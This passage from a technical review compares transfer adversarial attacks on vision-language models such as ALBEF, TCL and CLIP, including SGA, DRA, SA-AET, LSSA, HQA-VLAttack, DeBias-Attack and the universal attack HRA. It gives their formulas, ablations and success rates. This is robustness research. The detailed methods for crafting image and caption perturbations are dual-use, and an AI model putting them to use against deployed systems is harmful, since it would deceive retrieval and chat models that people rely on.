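| CLIP-CNN → TCL | 12.33 | 13.10 | 14.91 |

SGA has the highest rate in every row, and its success rates for transfer between ALBEF and TCL were far higher than those of any earlier attack. It also did better at R@10, a stricter measure, succeeding on TCL 16.48% of the time with ALBEF as the surrogate, compared with 1.47% for Co-Attack. On MSCOCO, its R@1 rate for the same pair was 58.56%, compared with 32.62% for Co-Attack. Repeated runs differed by less than a point in most tests.

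The same pattern holds for image retrieval with ALBEF and TCL, where SGA raised the success rate on TCL from 29.49% to 55.25%. In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, however, SGA broke 44.16% of image-retrieval matches, slightly fewer than Sep-Attack's 45.23%.

Ren and colleagues reran SGA in 2026 and got similar rates: 45.84% from ALBEF to TCL, 32.39% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and 12.41% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. But Co-Attack did better in their reruns than in 2023, so SGA's lead over it was smaller. The lead was still 27 points on TCL, but on CLIP-ViT it fell from almost ten points to less than three.

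The evidence therefore strongly supports SGA as a way to transfer attacks between ALBEF and TCL. It supports SGA much less as a general method, because changing a single word with BERT-Attack already achieves most of SGA's success on CLIP.

### Why transfer depends on the pair of models

ALBEF and TCL share an architecture and pretraining data, so a pixel pattern that disturbs one image encoder has a good chance of disturbing the other. Set-level guidance removes details that depend on one caption or one pixel grid, which makes the remaining pattern more likely to work on both models.

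CLIP's image encoders learned from different data and with a different objective than the surrogate's, and CLIP-CNN's encoder also has a different architecture. SGA varies the captions and the scales, but all its gradients come from the surrogate's one image encoder. If that encoder relies on features that CLIP does not use, the attacker cannot discover this by adding captions.

*Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) gives much the same explanation. It compares SGA's results by model type and finds that attacks made on one model work better on other models of the same type, whether fused or aligned. It attributes the gap to differences between the models' feature spaces. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for universal attacks, which apply one fixed change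 to many inputs and also lose much of their success on unseen models.

Comparing targets for a given surrogate, however, mixes how similar the models are with how easy the target is to fool. Comparing surrogates for a given target avoids this. CLIP-ViT lost 33.38% of its matches to attacks made on ALBEF, 33.87% to those made on TCL and 31.24% to those made on CLIP-CNN. CLIP-CNN was thus the worst surrogate of the three, despite being the same type of model as the target. At this pixel limit, attacks clearly transfer better within a type only for ALBEF and TCL, which have much more in common than their type.

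Differences between targets also explain most of the asymmetry, because CLIP-ViT is easier to mislead with one changed word than ALBEF is. SGA succeeded 33.38% of the time from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT but only 13.40% in the other direction. The word change alone succeeded 29.33% and 9.59% of the time. The gap is about 20 points in both cases, so almost all of it is present before anyone alters the image.

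One likely reason is that CLIP-ViT makes more mistakes than ALBEF even without an attack. The published percentages are consistent with 815 correct queries out of 1,000 for CLIP-ViT and 959 for ALBEF. A model that is less accurate on clean inputs probably also gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so a small change is enough to reverse them.

The other reason is the reranking step in fused models. SGA targets only the cosine similarity, so ALBEF's multimodal encoder can put a correct caption back in first place if it is still on the shortlist. When SGA is run on ALBEF itself, it moves the image far enough to push correct captions off the shortlist, but the effect is weaker when the attack is transferred from another model and may leave them on it.

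Resizing may add a little to the asymmetry. An image made on ALBEF is shrunk to 0.58 times its size for CLIP, which is within SGA's range of scales, but an image made on CLIP is enlarged to 1.71 times its size for ALBEF, which is outside that range.

Results for BLIP, whose matching mode makes it more similar to ALBEF than to CLIP, fit this pattern. Ren and colleagues found that SGA broke 36.07% of BLIP's text-retrieval matches when computed on ALBEF, but only 13.62% when computed on CLIP-CNN.

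Larger pixel changes do not close the gap between model types. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 with ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA's success rate rose to 87.88% on TCL but only to 36.69% on CLIP-ViT, about three points more than at the smaller limit. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two rates, and 22.42% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. It also reports that SGA breaks 53.26% of CLIP-CNN's matches when the attack is computed on CLIP-ViT and 41.89% when it is computed on TCL. At the smaller limit, CLIP-ViT led TCL by only one point, so similarity within the aligned type seems to matter more when the image change is larger.

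Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to overfitting to the surrogate. SGA computes its gradients only from copies of the current adversarial image, which it has optimized against the surrogate alone. They argue that the attack should also sample images closer to the clean original, which does not depend on the surrogate.

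## Sampling more images along the path of the attack

To get more variety than SGA's resized copies provide, Gao and colleagues compute the gradient at a blend of the current adversarial image, the previous one and the clean original, a method later papers call DRA.

DRA and its successors usually transfer better than SGA, but most of them report their main results at a pixel limit of 8/255, four times the usual limit. DRA's improvement against CLIP also seems to come more from changing the word attack than from the blending.

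### The case for more varied images

Gao and colleagues first measured how much the resized copies help. At 8/255 with ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA broke 70.07% of TCL's text-retrieval matches without the copies and 87.88% with them. On CLIP-ViT, the rates were 30.55% and 36.69%. On ALBEF, the rate was 99.9% with or without them.

The test shows that variety in scale helps, but it doesn't show that blending in the clean image would help too.

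Gao and colleagues also offer evidence from a quantity called information in weights, which estimates how much a network's weights depend on its training data. Networks with less of it tend to generalise better. When the researchers fed adversarial images to the four models, the quantity fell and then rose sharply over the course of SGA, but stayed low throughout DRA. The quantity describes networks rather than images, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer.

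### One step of DRA

Let $v$ be the clean image and $v'_i$ the adversarial image after step $i$. The images $v$, $v'_{i-1}$ and $v'_i$ are the corners of a triangle in the space of pixel values, and any point in the triangle is a weighted average of them:

$$e=\lambda v+\beta v'_{i-1}+\gamma v'_i,\qquad \lambda+\beta+\gamma=1$$

Each step then goes as follows.

1. DRA draws five samples $e_1,\dots,e_5$ from the triangle.
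2. It computes the gradient of the loss at each sample and turns it into a trial step, $p_k=\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L(e_k,t))$.
3. It adds each trial step to the current image $v'_i$ and checks the similarity with the caption. It keeps the sample whose trial step lowers the similarity most, which Gao and colleagues call text-guided selection.
4. It resizes that sample to SGA's five scales, adds the gradients and moves the current image one step in the resulting direction.

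The samples only supply gradients. The attack never replaces the current image with a sample.

In an example with two pixel values per image, the clean image is (100, 100), the previous adversarial image is (104, 104) and the current one is (106, 102). The step size is two levels. The table shows three possible samples, with invented trial steps and similarities.

| Weights: clean, previous, current | Sample | Trial step | Current image after trial step | Similarity with caption |
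|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | (105.0, 102.2) | (+2, −2) | (108, 100) | 0.31 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (103.6, 102.8) | (+2, +2) | (108, 104) | 0.34 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (101.8, 101.4) | (−2, +2) | (104, 104) | 0.36 |

DRA would keep the first sample, sum the gradients of its five resized copies, and use that sum to move each value of (106, 102) by two levels.

Because the weights add up to one, a sample is also the clean image plus a weakened version of the adversarial pattern. If $\delta_i=v'_i-v$ is the change made so far, then

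$$e=v+\beta\,\delta_{i-1}+\gamma\,\delta_i$$

DRA weakens the pattern only slightly. Gao and colleagues found that the current image usually made up over 60% of the chosen sample, and the clean image about 5–15%. With weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, no pixel value in the sample can differ from the current image by more than 1.1 levels at 8/255, or 0.3 levels at 2/255. The text-guided selection may be partly responsible, since it picks whatever works best on the surrogate, while DRA is meant to reduce dependence on the surrogate.

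Drawing more samples did not help much either. With three to seven samples, the success rate from ALBEF stayed between 89.88% and 91.57% on TCL and between 45.40% and 46.26% on CLIP-ViT. The extra gradients make DRA about 1.6 to 2.3 times slower than SGA.

### The changed word attack

SGA chooses its final word to move the caption away from the finished adversarial image. DRA moves the caption away from all three corners of the last triangle, with most of the weight on the clean image. If the attack takes $T$ steps,

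$$t'=\underset{\tilde t\,\in\,B[t,\epsilon_t]}{\arg\max}\;-\big(0.6\,s(v,\tilde t)+0.2\,s(v'_T,\tilde t)+0.2\,s(v'_{T-1},\tilde t)\big)$$

Gao and colleagues give the same reason as for the image: the clean picture does not depend on the surrogate.

They chose these weights by testing alternatives at 8/255. Raising the clean image's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the success rate on CLIP-ViT from about 42% to 46%, but changed the rate on TCL by only about one point. The effects also varied by target in their ablation, where removing the image sampling hurt DRA more on TCL and removing the new word objective hurt it more on the CLIP models. The sampling therefore matters most when the target closely resembles the surrogate, while the word objective matters most for less similar targets.

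### DRA at two pixel limits

Gao and colleagues took most of their settings from SGA but raised the pixel limit to 8/255 for their main results. They repeated the tests at 2/255 in their appendix. The table gives R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Surrogate → target | SGA, 2/255 (%) | DRA, 2/255 (%) | SGA, 8/255 (%) | DRA, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 45.42 | 49.74 | 87.88 | 91.57 |
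| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 33.38 | 39.14 | 36.69 | 46.26 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 38.76 | 45.47 | 53.26 | 64.88 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 13.40 | 12.51 | 22.42 | 27.84 |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 16.23 | 14.65 | 25.08 | 27.82 |

On TCL, the larger pixel limit alone raises SGA's success rate by 42 points, about ten times as much as DRA adds at either limit. At 2/255, DRA does slightly worse than SGA when attacks are transferred from CLIP-ViT to the two fused models, except in image retrieval on ALBEF, where it does better (30.00% against 27.22%). The triangle shrinks with the pixel limit, which may partly explain why DRA gains less at 2/255.

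### Sampling nearer the clean image

*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) extended DRA into a method called SA-AET. The method divides the triangle into six regions, according to which corner is nearest and which is second nearest, and samples from each region separately.

The best region was the one nearest the clean image and second nearest the previous adversarial image, where $\lambda>\beta>\gamma$. At its centre, the weights are about 0.61 for the clean image, 0.28 for the previous adversarial image and 0.11 for the current one, so a typical sample keeps only about 40% of the adversarial pattern. DRA's chosen samples mostly lay near the current image, so SA-AET gives stronger support than DRA does to the original argument for using the clean image.

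SA-AET also changes how the attack measures similarity. Jia and colleagues argue that image embeddings contain a lot of information that has nothing to do with text, and that an attack on this information depends too much on the surrogate. They take a random 40% of the test captions, find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the captions' embeddings, and put these vectors into the columns of a matrix $U$. Multiplying by $P=UU^\top$ keeps only the part of an embedding that lies within this span. For an image embedding $a$ and a caption embedding $b$, both of length $d$, the new similarity is

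$$\frac{(Pa)\cdot(Pb)}{d}$$

Published results make it possible to separate the two changes. All these rates are for text retrieval from ALBEF at 8/255.

| Attack | TCL (%) | CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87.88 | 36.69 | 39.59 |
| DRA | 91.57 | 46.26 | 49.55 |
| DRA with projection | 94.84 | 49.08 | 53.51 |
| SA-AET | 96.42 | 55.58 | 57.22 |

The projection added three to four points on each target. The step from there to SA-AET, presumably due to sampling only from the best region, added 1.6 points on TCL but 6.5 on CLIP-ViT. So better sampling can help against a different type of model, at least at this pixel limit. (Even at 16/255, neither DRA nor SA-AET often fools chat models.)

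It is unclear why the projection helps. Because $P$ is a projection, $(Pa)\cdot(Pb)=a\cdot(Pb)$, and if the caption's embedding $b$ already lies in the span, this equals $a\cdot b$. The part of the image embedding that the projection removes is perpendicular to the captions, so it never affected the dot product. ALBEF's embeddings have 256 dimensions, and even 10% of the test captions gives 500 vectors, which is probably enough to span the whole space, in which case $P$ changes nothing.

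The measured gain may therefore come from an implementation detail, such as leaving out the directions in which the captions vary least. The number of captions made little difference. The rate on CLIP-ViT was 47.73% with 10% of the captions and 48.71% with all of them.

Jia and colleagues also compared the loss a transferred attack causes on the target model with the loss caused by an attack computed directly on that model. By this measure, DRA was only modestly better than SGA across the 12 pairs of models, while SA-AET was clearly better than both.

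### The theoretical argument for the triangle

Jia and colleagues also try to prove that sampling from the triangle improves transfer. They start from a finding by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021) that adversarial changes transfer better when pixels interact less. Two pixels interact if the effect on the loss of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. For small changes, the interaction between pixels $i$ and $j$ is roughly $\delta(i)\,H_{ij}\,\delta(j)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

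The proof uses a simplified attack that adds the plain gradient at each step, with fixed weights $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Let $g$ now be the gradient at the clean image. Near that image, the gradient after a change $\delta$ is approximately $g+H\delta$. Applying this repeatedly gives the total change after $T$ steps:

$$\delta_T\approx T\,g+\left[\tfrac{(T-1)(T-2)}{2}\,\beta+\tfrac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\gamma\right]Hg$$

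Putting this into the formula for the interaction and averaging over all pairs of pixels gives

$$T^2A+\left[T(T-1)(T-2)\,\beta+T^2(T-1)\,\gamma\right]B$$

Here $A$ is the average of $g(i)\,g(j)\,H_{ij}$, and $B$ is the average of $g(i)\,H_{ij}\,(Hg)(j)$. (The theorem as printed has a different formula. This one comes from the end of its proof, and unlike the printed one it gives the stated result for SGA.)

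Jia and colleagues treat SGA as the case where $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so that every gradient comes from the current image. Subtracting the interaction for the triangle from the interaction for SGA leaves

$$T(T-1)\,(\lambda T+2\beta)\,B$$

The argument holds only if $B$ is positive. Averaging over all pairs of $n$ pixel values gives $B=\|Hg\|^2/n^2$, which is positive unless $Hg=0$. Sampling from the triangle therefore reduces the interaction in this model. With ten steps, the coefficient of $B$ is 900 for SGA, 774 for weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and 306 for weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

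Unlike this model, the real attacks use only the sign of the gradient, clip the pixels to the limit, resize the images and choose among random samples. Without resizing, the "SGA" in the proof is just repeated gradient ascent. The approximation ignores higher-order terms, which could matter after ten steps. The link between interaction and transfer is an observed correlation, so even a perfect calculation of the interaction would not prove that the attack transfers better.

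The formula also fails to predict which part of the triangle works best. Interaction is lowest when $\lambda=1$, which would mean reusing the clean image's gradient at every step. Among the centres of the six regions, interaction is highest in the region closest to the current image and next closest to the previous image. But the region that transferred worst in the tests was closest to the previous image and next closest to the current one.

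### Shuffling parts of the image

Rearranging the image is another way to vary the gradients. In November 2025, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* introduced the Local Shuffle and Sample-based Attack (LSSA). It picks a block half as high and half as wide as the image, cuts it into four and shuffles the pieces. It does this 20 times per step and averages the gradients. Shuffling blocks across the whole image instead lowered the success rate on ALBEF itself from 97.24% to 91.97%, probably because matching a caption depends on where things are in the image.

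LSSA then chooses the word change using both the clean image and random neighbours of the adversarial image, with equal weight on each part. This resembles DRA's word objective.

At the usual perturbation limit of 2/255, attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL succeeded more often with LSSA than with SGA, by 14.75 points in text retrieval (59.43% against 44.68%) and 10.05 points in image retrieval. In the ablation, local shuffling accounted for about half of the text-retrieval gain. Adding it to a two-stage version of SGA raised the success rate from 45.42% to 52.79%, adding sampled neighbours raised it to 56.16%, and adding momentum raised it to 59.43%. Using 30 neighbours instead of one made no difference on TCL.

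LSSA's lead over SGA in text retrieval was only 3.07 points against CLIP-ViT and 3.33 points for attacks transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. DRA did better than LSSA on CLIP-ViT at this limit (39.14% compared with 36.32%), although it was almost ten points behind on TCL.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, use a stronger rearrangement called block shuffle and rotation (BSR). BSR comes from attacks on image classifiers, and another group had already added it to SGA. The paper's attack, 2S-GDA, combines BSR with resizing and drops SGA's second text attack. It also considers replacing any of three influential words instead of one, adds synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet to BERT's suggestions, and keeps the single replacement that does the most damage.

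Chen and colleagues use the 8/255 limit, so the 89.67% they report for SGA from ALBEF to TCL is almost twice the 45.42% from 2023. LSSA's results at 8/255 allow a comparison of all the methods. The table gives R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Attack at 8/255 | ALBEF → TCL (%) | ALBEF → CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN (%) | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87.88 | 36.69 | 53.26 | 22.42 |
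| DRA | 91.57 | 46.26 | 64.88 | 27.84 |
| SA-AET | 96.42 | 55.58 | 71.01 | 36.60 |
| LSSA | 96.00 | 54.36 | 77.27 | 45.88 |
| SGA with BSR | 94.20 | 63.68 | 83.52 | 49.64 |
| 2S-GDA | 97.26 | 74.85 | 90.04 | 54.54 |

The rows come from different papers, which report rates for SGA on these pairs that differ by up to 2.5 points. Most of the gaps on CLIP are much larger than that. From TCL to ALBEF, though, SA-AET did better than 2S-GDA, with 98.85% against 97.50%.

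In the ablation by Chen and colleagues, dropping the second text attack helped most. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, putting it back lowered the success rate from 74.72% to 64.91%, while removing either part of the wider word search lowered it by about three points. They did not test removing BSR, but their main results show that it matters more than any of these changes. Adding BSR to SGA raised the rate on CLIP-ViT from 39.14% to 63.68%. It also raised SA-AET's rate by about 20 points but did not improve DRA's, which is hard to explain if the three implementations apply it in the same way.

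At 8/255, then, rearranging the picture helps much more against a different type of model than blending in the clean image does. Rearranging may help much less at 2/255. LSSA's shuffling is a milder version of the same idea, and when attacks transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, its lead over SGA falls from 17 points at 8/255 to three at 2/255.

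## Changing the signal that guides the attack

SGA, DRA and their successors all try to push an image away from its own captions, and differ mainly in the images they use to compute gradients. Other researchers think the weakness lies in that aim. Some also pull the image towards captions that don't belong to it, some choose the replacement word differently, and some subtract the part of the gradient that seems specific to the surrogate model. Universal attacks go further and learn a single change from a whole dataset.

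Several of these methods have much higher reported transfer rates than SGA at the usual pixel limit of 2/255. In the most useful ablation at that limit, however, most of the gain comes from the choice of word and little from the new image signal.

### Pulling the image towards the wrong captions

*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how SGA and DRA change image-caption similarities on ALBEF. Both attacks lowered an image's similarity to its own captions, but also to other images' captions, so the correct caption may keep its rank even though its score has dropped a lot.

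Whether an attack breaks the match between an image and its caption depends on the gap in similarity between the correct caption and the closest wrong one. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.40 with its correct caption and 0.30 and 0.25 with two wrong ones. An attack that lowers all three scores by 0.20 leaves 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so the gap is still 0.10 and the correct caption still ranks first. An attack that lowers the correct caption's score by only 0.08 and raises the closest wrong one's by 0.05 breaks the match, because the scores become 0.32, 0.35 and 0.25.

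The same applies to image retrieval when the attacker alters every image in the collection, as Liu and colleagues assume. If all the images' scores drop together, the right image keeps its place. (Someone who altered only one stored image would benefit from a general drop, because the other images would keep their scores.)

HQA-VLAttack starts with the text. For each word in the caption, it collects substitutes whose word vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the original word's. These vectors are "counter-fitted", meaning researchers have adjusted them so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. For words missing from the set, the attack uses BERT's suggestions instead. It tries every substitute at every position and keeps the single replacement that moves the caption furthest from the clean image. Liu and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors to avoid swaps such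 as "hate" for "love", which BERT can propose because both words fit the sentence. But their search is also much wider than BERT-Attack's, which tries ten candidates at one position.

The image attack has two parts. PGD first moves the image's features away from the clean ones in every layer of the encoder, with more weight on layers whose summary vector is closer to the final one. It then maximizes

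$$\sum_{j}\Big(-10\sum_{t\in T_p}s\big(g(v',r_j),t\big)+\sum_{t\in T_n}s\big(g(v',r_j),t\big)\Big)$$

Here $T_p$ contains the image's own captions, both original and altered, and $T_n$ contains the altered captions of the other images in a batch of 16. As in SGA, $g(v',r_j)$ is the image resized by the factor $r_j$.

As in SGA, the captions affect the image only through their sum, but here the sum is weighted. A model's caption embeddings usually share a component, $m$. Moving the image along $m$ changes its similarity with every caption by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If each image has five captions, $T_p$ has 10 members and $T_n$ has 75. The image's own captions then contribute $-100m$ to the sum and the wrong captions $+75m$, which cancels three quarters of this wasted movement and leaves $-25m$. This may be why larger batches worked better.

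The same calculation shows that the attack is limited because it pulls the image towards the average wrong caption in the batch, whereas the match fails when the closest wrong caption in the whole collection ranks above the correct one. The Feature Guidance Attack instead gives closer captions more weight.

With image perturbations limited to 2/255 and one word replaced, HQA-VLAttack broke 73.02% of TCL's text-retrieval matches on Flickr30k using ALBEF as the surrogate, compared with 49.74% for DRA. With the same surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the target, the rates were 52.15% and 39.14%. Transfer from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF is usually hard, and the rates there were 25.13% and 12.51%. On MSCOCO, HQA-VLAttack led DRA by 25 points from ALBEF to TCL.

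Liu and colleagues removed each component in turn, and every removal lowered the success rate on TCL. *Adversarial Example Transfer Method for Vision-Language Pre-Training Models* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds mismatched pairs to SA-AET, which gives a better idea of how much the wrong pairs contribute by themselves. Its text step moves the caption away from its own image and towards an unrelated one. Its image step uses equal numbers of wrong and correct captions, with equal weight, so the common part $m$ cancels completely.

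If the altered image and text still have a similarity above 0.3, a refinement step attacks the intermediate layers of the multimodal encoder. About 63% of the pairs go through this step. The table gives R@1 rates from ALBEF to TCL at 2/255.

| Version | Text retrieval (%) | Image retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.00 | 57.71 |
| With mismatched pairs | 51.23 | 59.33 |
| With refinement | 50.36 | 59.45 |
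| With both | 54.58 | 59.61 |

Mismatched pairs alone add about two points. The full method's average lead over SA-AET was only 1.03 points on Flickr30k and 0.68 on MSCOCO. Pei and colleagues also report lower success rates on MSCOCO than on Flickr30k. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found the opposite, so the absolute rates in Pei and colleagues' paper may not be comparable with those in other papers.

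Two points is much smaller than HQA-VLAttack's 23-point lead over DRA on the same pair of models. Most of that lead probably comes from the wider word search and the attack on every layer, though the comparison is rough because the two methods weight the wrong captions differently.

### Closer interaction between image and text

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* that SGA treats the image and the text too separately. Their method, CMI-Attack, makes two changes.

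Embedding guidance changes the source of the substitute words to GloVe, a set of word vectors built from statistics on which words occur together. It keeps the substitute that separates the caption most from the image. If GloVe doesn't contain the original word, the candidates come from BERT.

Interaction enhancement changes the image attack. While choosing the words, CMI-Attack also computes the gradient with respect to the image. It then carries this gradient into the image attack as the start of a running sum:

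$$g_{k+1}=0.9\,g_k+\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

CMI-Attack uses ordinary momentum but starts it with gradients from the text stage, by default just one, so the natural comparison is SGA with momentum. In text retrieval, attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL succeeded 62.17% of the time with CMI-Attack and 49.00% with SGA with momentum. On CLIP-ViT, the rates were 41.84% and 33.99%.

Fu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. These rates are averages of text and image retrieval at R@1, with ALBEF as the surrogate.

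| Changes included | TCL (%) | CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.38 | 41.96 | 44.87 |
| Interaction enhancement | 54.10 | 42.54 | 45.49 |
| Embedding guidance | 62.19 | 47.33 | 49.54 |
| Both | 65.91 | 48.00 | 50.46 |

Embedding guidance alone provides 10.8 of the 14.5 points gained on TCL and 5.4 of the 6 points gained on CLIP-ViT. Carrying image gradients over from the text stage has little effect on the CLIP models.

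Another test changed only the source of CMI-Attack's replacement words. On TCL, the attack success rate on text retrieval was 30.66% with WordNet synonyms, 48.68% with BERT's suggestions and 61.75% with GloVe. Some of the successful GloVe captions may describe a different picture, because words used in similar contexts get similar GloVe vectors even when they mean different things, as "north" and "south" do. Embedding guidance also accepts every word above a similarity threshold, so it may have more candidates to try than BERT-Attack's ten.

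HQA-VLAttack transfers better than CMI-Attack even though its vectors should exclude most antonyms, so a change of meaning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both methods also differ from the SGA baseline in that they choose the words before altering the image and omit SGA's second text attack.

*OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023) changes how SGA weights the pairs of image copies and captions. SGA weights all pairs equally, although an enlarged copy that shows only part of a scene may match one caption much better than the others. OT-Attack uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods between several sources and destinations at the lowest total cost. It defines the mismatch between copy $i$ and caption $j$ as $C_{ij}=1-s_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is their similarity, and finds the weights $T_{ij}$ that minimize $\sum T_{ij}C_{ij}$ while each copy and each caption keeps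 a fixed total weight. Close matches therefore tend to get more weight, and PGD changes the image to increase the sum. OT-Attack broke 52.37% of TCL's matches, seven points more than SGA, but only 34.85% of CLIP-ViT's, a gain of 1.5 points. Some of the gain may not come from the matching, because OT-Attack used six image sizes and mirrored the images, while SGA used five sizes without mirroring. However, Han and colleagues found that SGA's success on TCL eventually falls as the number of copies grows, so the extra copies might not have helped SGA.

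### Subtracting what is peculiar to the surrogate

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct remedy for overfitting to the surrogate. They think part of each gradient reflects the surrogate's own biases and has little to do with the image.

To test this, they computed pixel changes on CLIP-ViT using real photographs, random noise and the average of all images in the dataset, then added each change to the real photographs. All three kinds fooled CLIP-ViT. The changes computed on noise or on the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, but kept more of it on CLIP-CNN, which is from the same family as CLIP-ViT.

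Their method, DeBias-Attack, uses the average image to estimate the unwanted part of the gradient. Each step goes as follows.

1. A main pixel change takes one PGD step on the real image.
2. A reference change takes one step on the average image, to which the attack adds a little fresh noise each time. An extra term in the loss keeps its effect on the real image different from the main change's.
3. The attack adds each change to the real image separately and computes two gradients there, $g_m$ for the main change and $g_r$ for the reference change.
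4. It removes most of the part of $g_m$ that points along $g_r$:

$$d=g_m-\beta\,\frac{\max(g_m\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

5. A third pixel change, which becomes the final adversarial pattern, moves by the sign of its own gradient plus $d$.
6. The attack chooses the replacement word again, using both the clean and the altered image.

The strength parameter $\beta$ sets how much to remove. For example, if an image has two pixel values, with $g_m=(3,1)$ and $g_r=(2,0)$, the fraction equals 1.5, and $\beta=0.9$ gives the corrected direction $(0.3,\,1)$. Setting $\beta=1$ would give $(0,\,1)$, and $\beta$ above 1 would make the first entry negative.

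The correction affects the final image less than this suggests, because the gradient added in step 5 is uncorrected. If that gradient is also $(3,1)$, the sum is $(3.3,\,2)$, and both pixels move the same way as they would without the correction. The correction changes a pixel's direction only where the subtracted part outweighs the two gradients combined.

Yu and colleagues varied $\beta$ with ALBEF as the surrogate. The table gives R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k at 8/255.

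| $\beta$ | TCL (%) | CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.26 | 56.93 | 59.26 |
| 0.5 | 92.25 | 61.10 | 64.62 |
| 0.8 | 91.30 | 66.47 | 67.13 |
| 0.9 | 91.89 | 70.06 | 70.88 |
| 1.0 | 89.46 | 63.93 | 66.92 |
| 1.5 | 88.72 | 61.60 | 64.50 |

The best setting gains 13 points on CLIP-ViT and loses about one on TCL. This fits the theory well, because TCL closely resembles ALBEF, so some of what the correction removes would have worked on TCL too.

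The size of the gain is less certain. The rate on CLIP-ViT falls by six points between $\beta=0.9$ and $\beta=1.0$, for no obvious reason. The settings on either side of the peak suggest a gain of seven to ten points. The reference image matters less than $\beta$. Replacing the average image with plain grey but keeping the noise lowered the rate on CLIP-ViT by 1.4 points, and removing the noise but keeping the average image lowered it by 4.2.

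DeBias-Attack does best between different types of model. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF it succeeded 61.52% of the time, compared with 36.40% for SA-AET and 51.83% for GLEAM, a recent attack that transforms the image both globally and locally. From TCL to ALBEF, however, it did worse than both (93.43%, against 98.73% and 98.17%). From ALBEF to TCL, the main results give 97.68% but the ablations give 91.89% with the same $\beta$ and reference image. SA-AET's rate of 96.20% lies between the two, so it is unclear which attack is better on that pair. (Yu and colleagues also report gains over SA-AET on chat models.)

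### One change for every input

All the attacks so far start afresh for each image. A universal attack instead learns one pixel pattern and one set of replacement words from a training set, then applies them to everything. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduces such an attack, HRA, which looks for the pattern $\delta$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\,f_I(x_i)\big)+L\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\,f_T(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

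over $n$ training pairs of an image $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$. $L$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These are nearly the same two terms as in Co-Attack's objective for CLIP, except that HRA adds them up over the dataset and uses clean captions. HRA steadies the search by combining each gradient with past gradients and with estimates of the gradients at the next few steps.

For the text, HRA masks each word of each training caption in turn to find the words whose absence shifts the embeddings most. It then puts these words into other captions at random and ranks them by the disruption they cause. The top-ranked words become the triggers. In a new caption, a trigger replaces either a random word or the most important one.

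This method takes much less computation than SGA. With two look-ahead steps, training took 553 seconds on a workstation with one GPU. After that, altering a new image only requires resizing the pattern and adding it, whereas SGA makes 50 passes through the image encoder for every image. Replacing a random word needs no model, but finding the most important word takes some computation for each caption.

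The drop in success is clearest when attacks transfer between similar models. The stronger version of HRA, trained on ALBEF with a pixel limit of 12/255 (six times the usual one), broke 91.76% of ALBEF's text-retrieval matches and 65.12% of TCL's. SGA had broken 87.88% of TCL's with a limit of 8/255. HRA still did much better than C-PGC, an earlier universal attack on both images and text, which broke 43.94% of TCL's.

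HRA can exceed SGA's published success rates when attacks transfer between different types of model. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, it succeeded 40.98% of the time, compared with 22.42% for SGA at 8/255. HRA's larger pixel limit may help, but so do its trigger words. In image retrieval on the same pair, the words alone broke 57.95% of the matches, and the full attack broke 70.28%. Unlike the words BERT suggests, HRA's triggers don't have to fit the sentence, and according to the paper, human readers can notice them.

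### Which methods faced the same test

OT-Attack, CMI-Attack and HQA-VLAttack kept to the usual limits on pixel and word changes. The table gives their R@1 rates for text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Attack at 2/255 | ALBEF → TCL (%) | ALBEF → CLIP-ViT (%) | CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN (%) | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 45.42 | 33.38 | 38.76 | 13.40 |
| OT-Attack | 52.37 | 34.85 | 43.55 | 14.29 |
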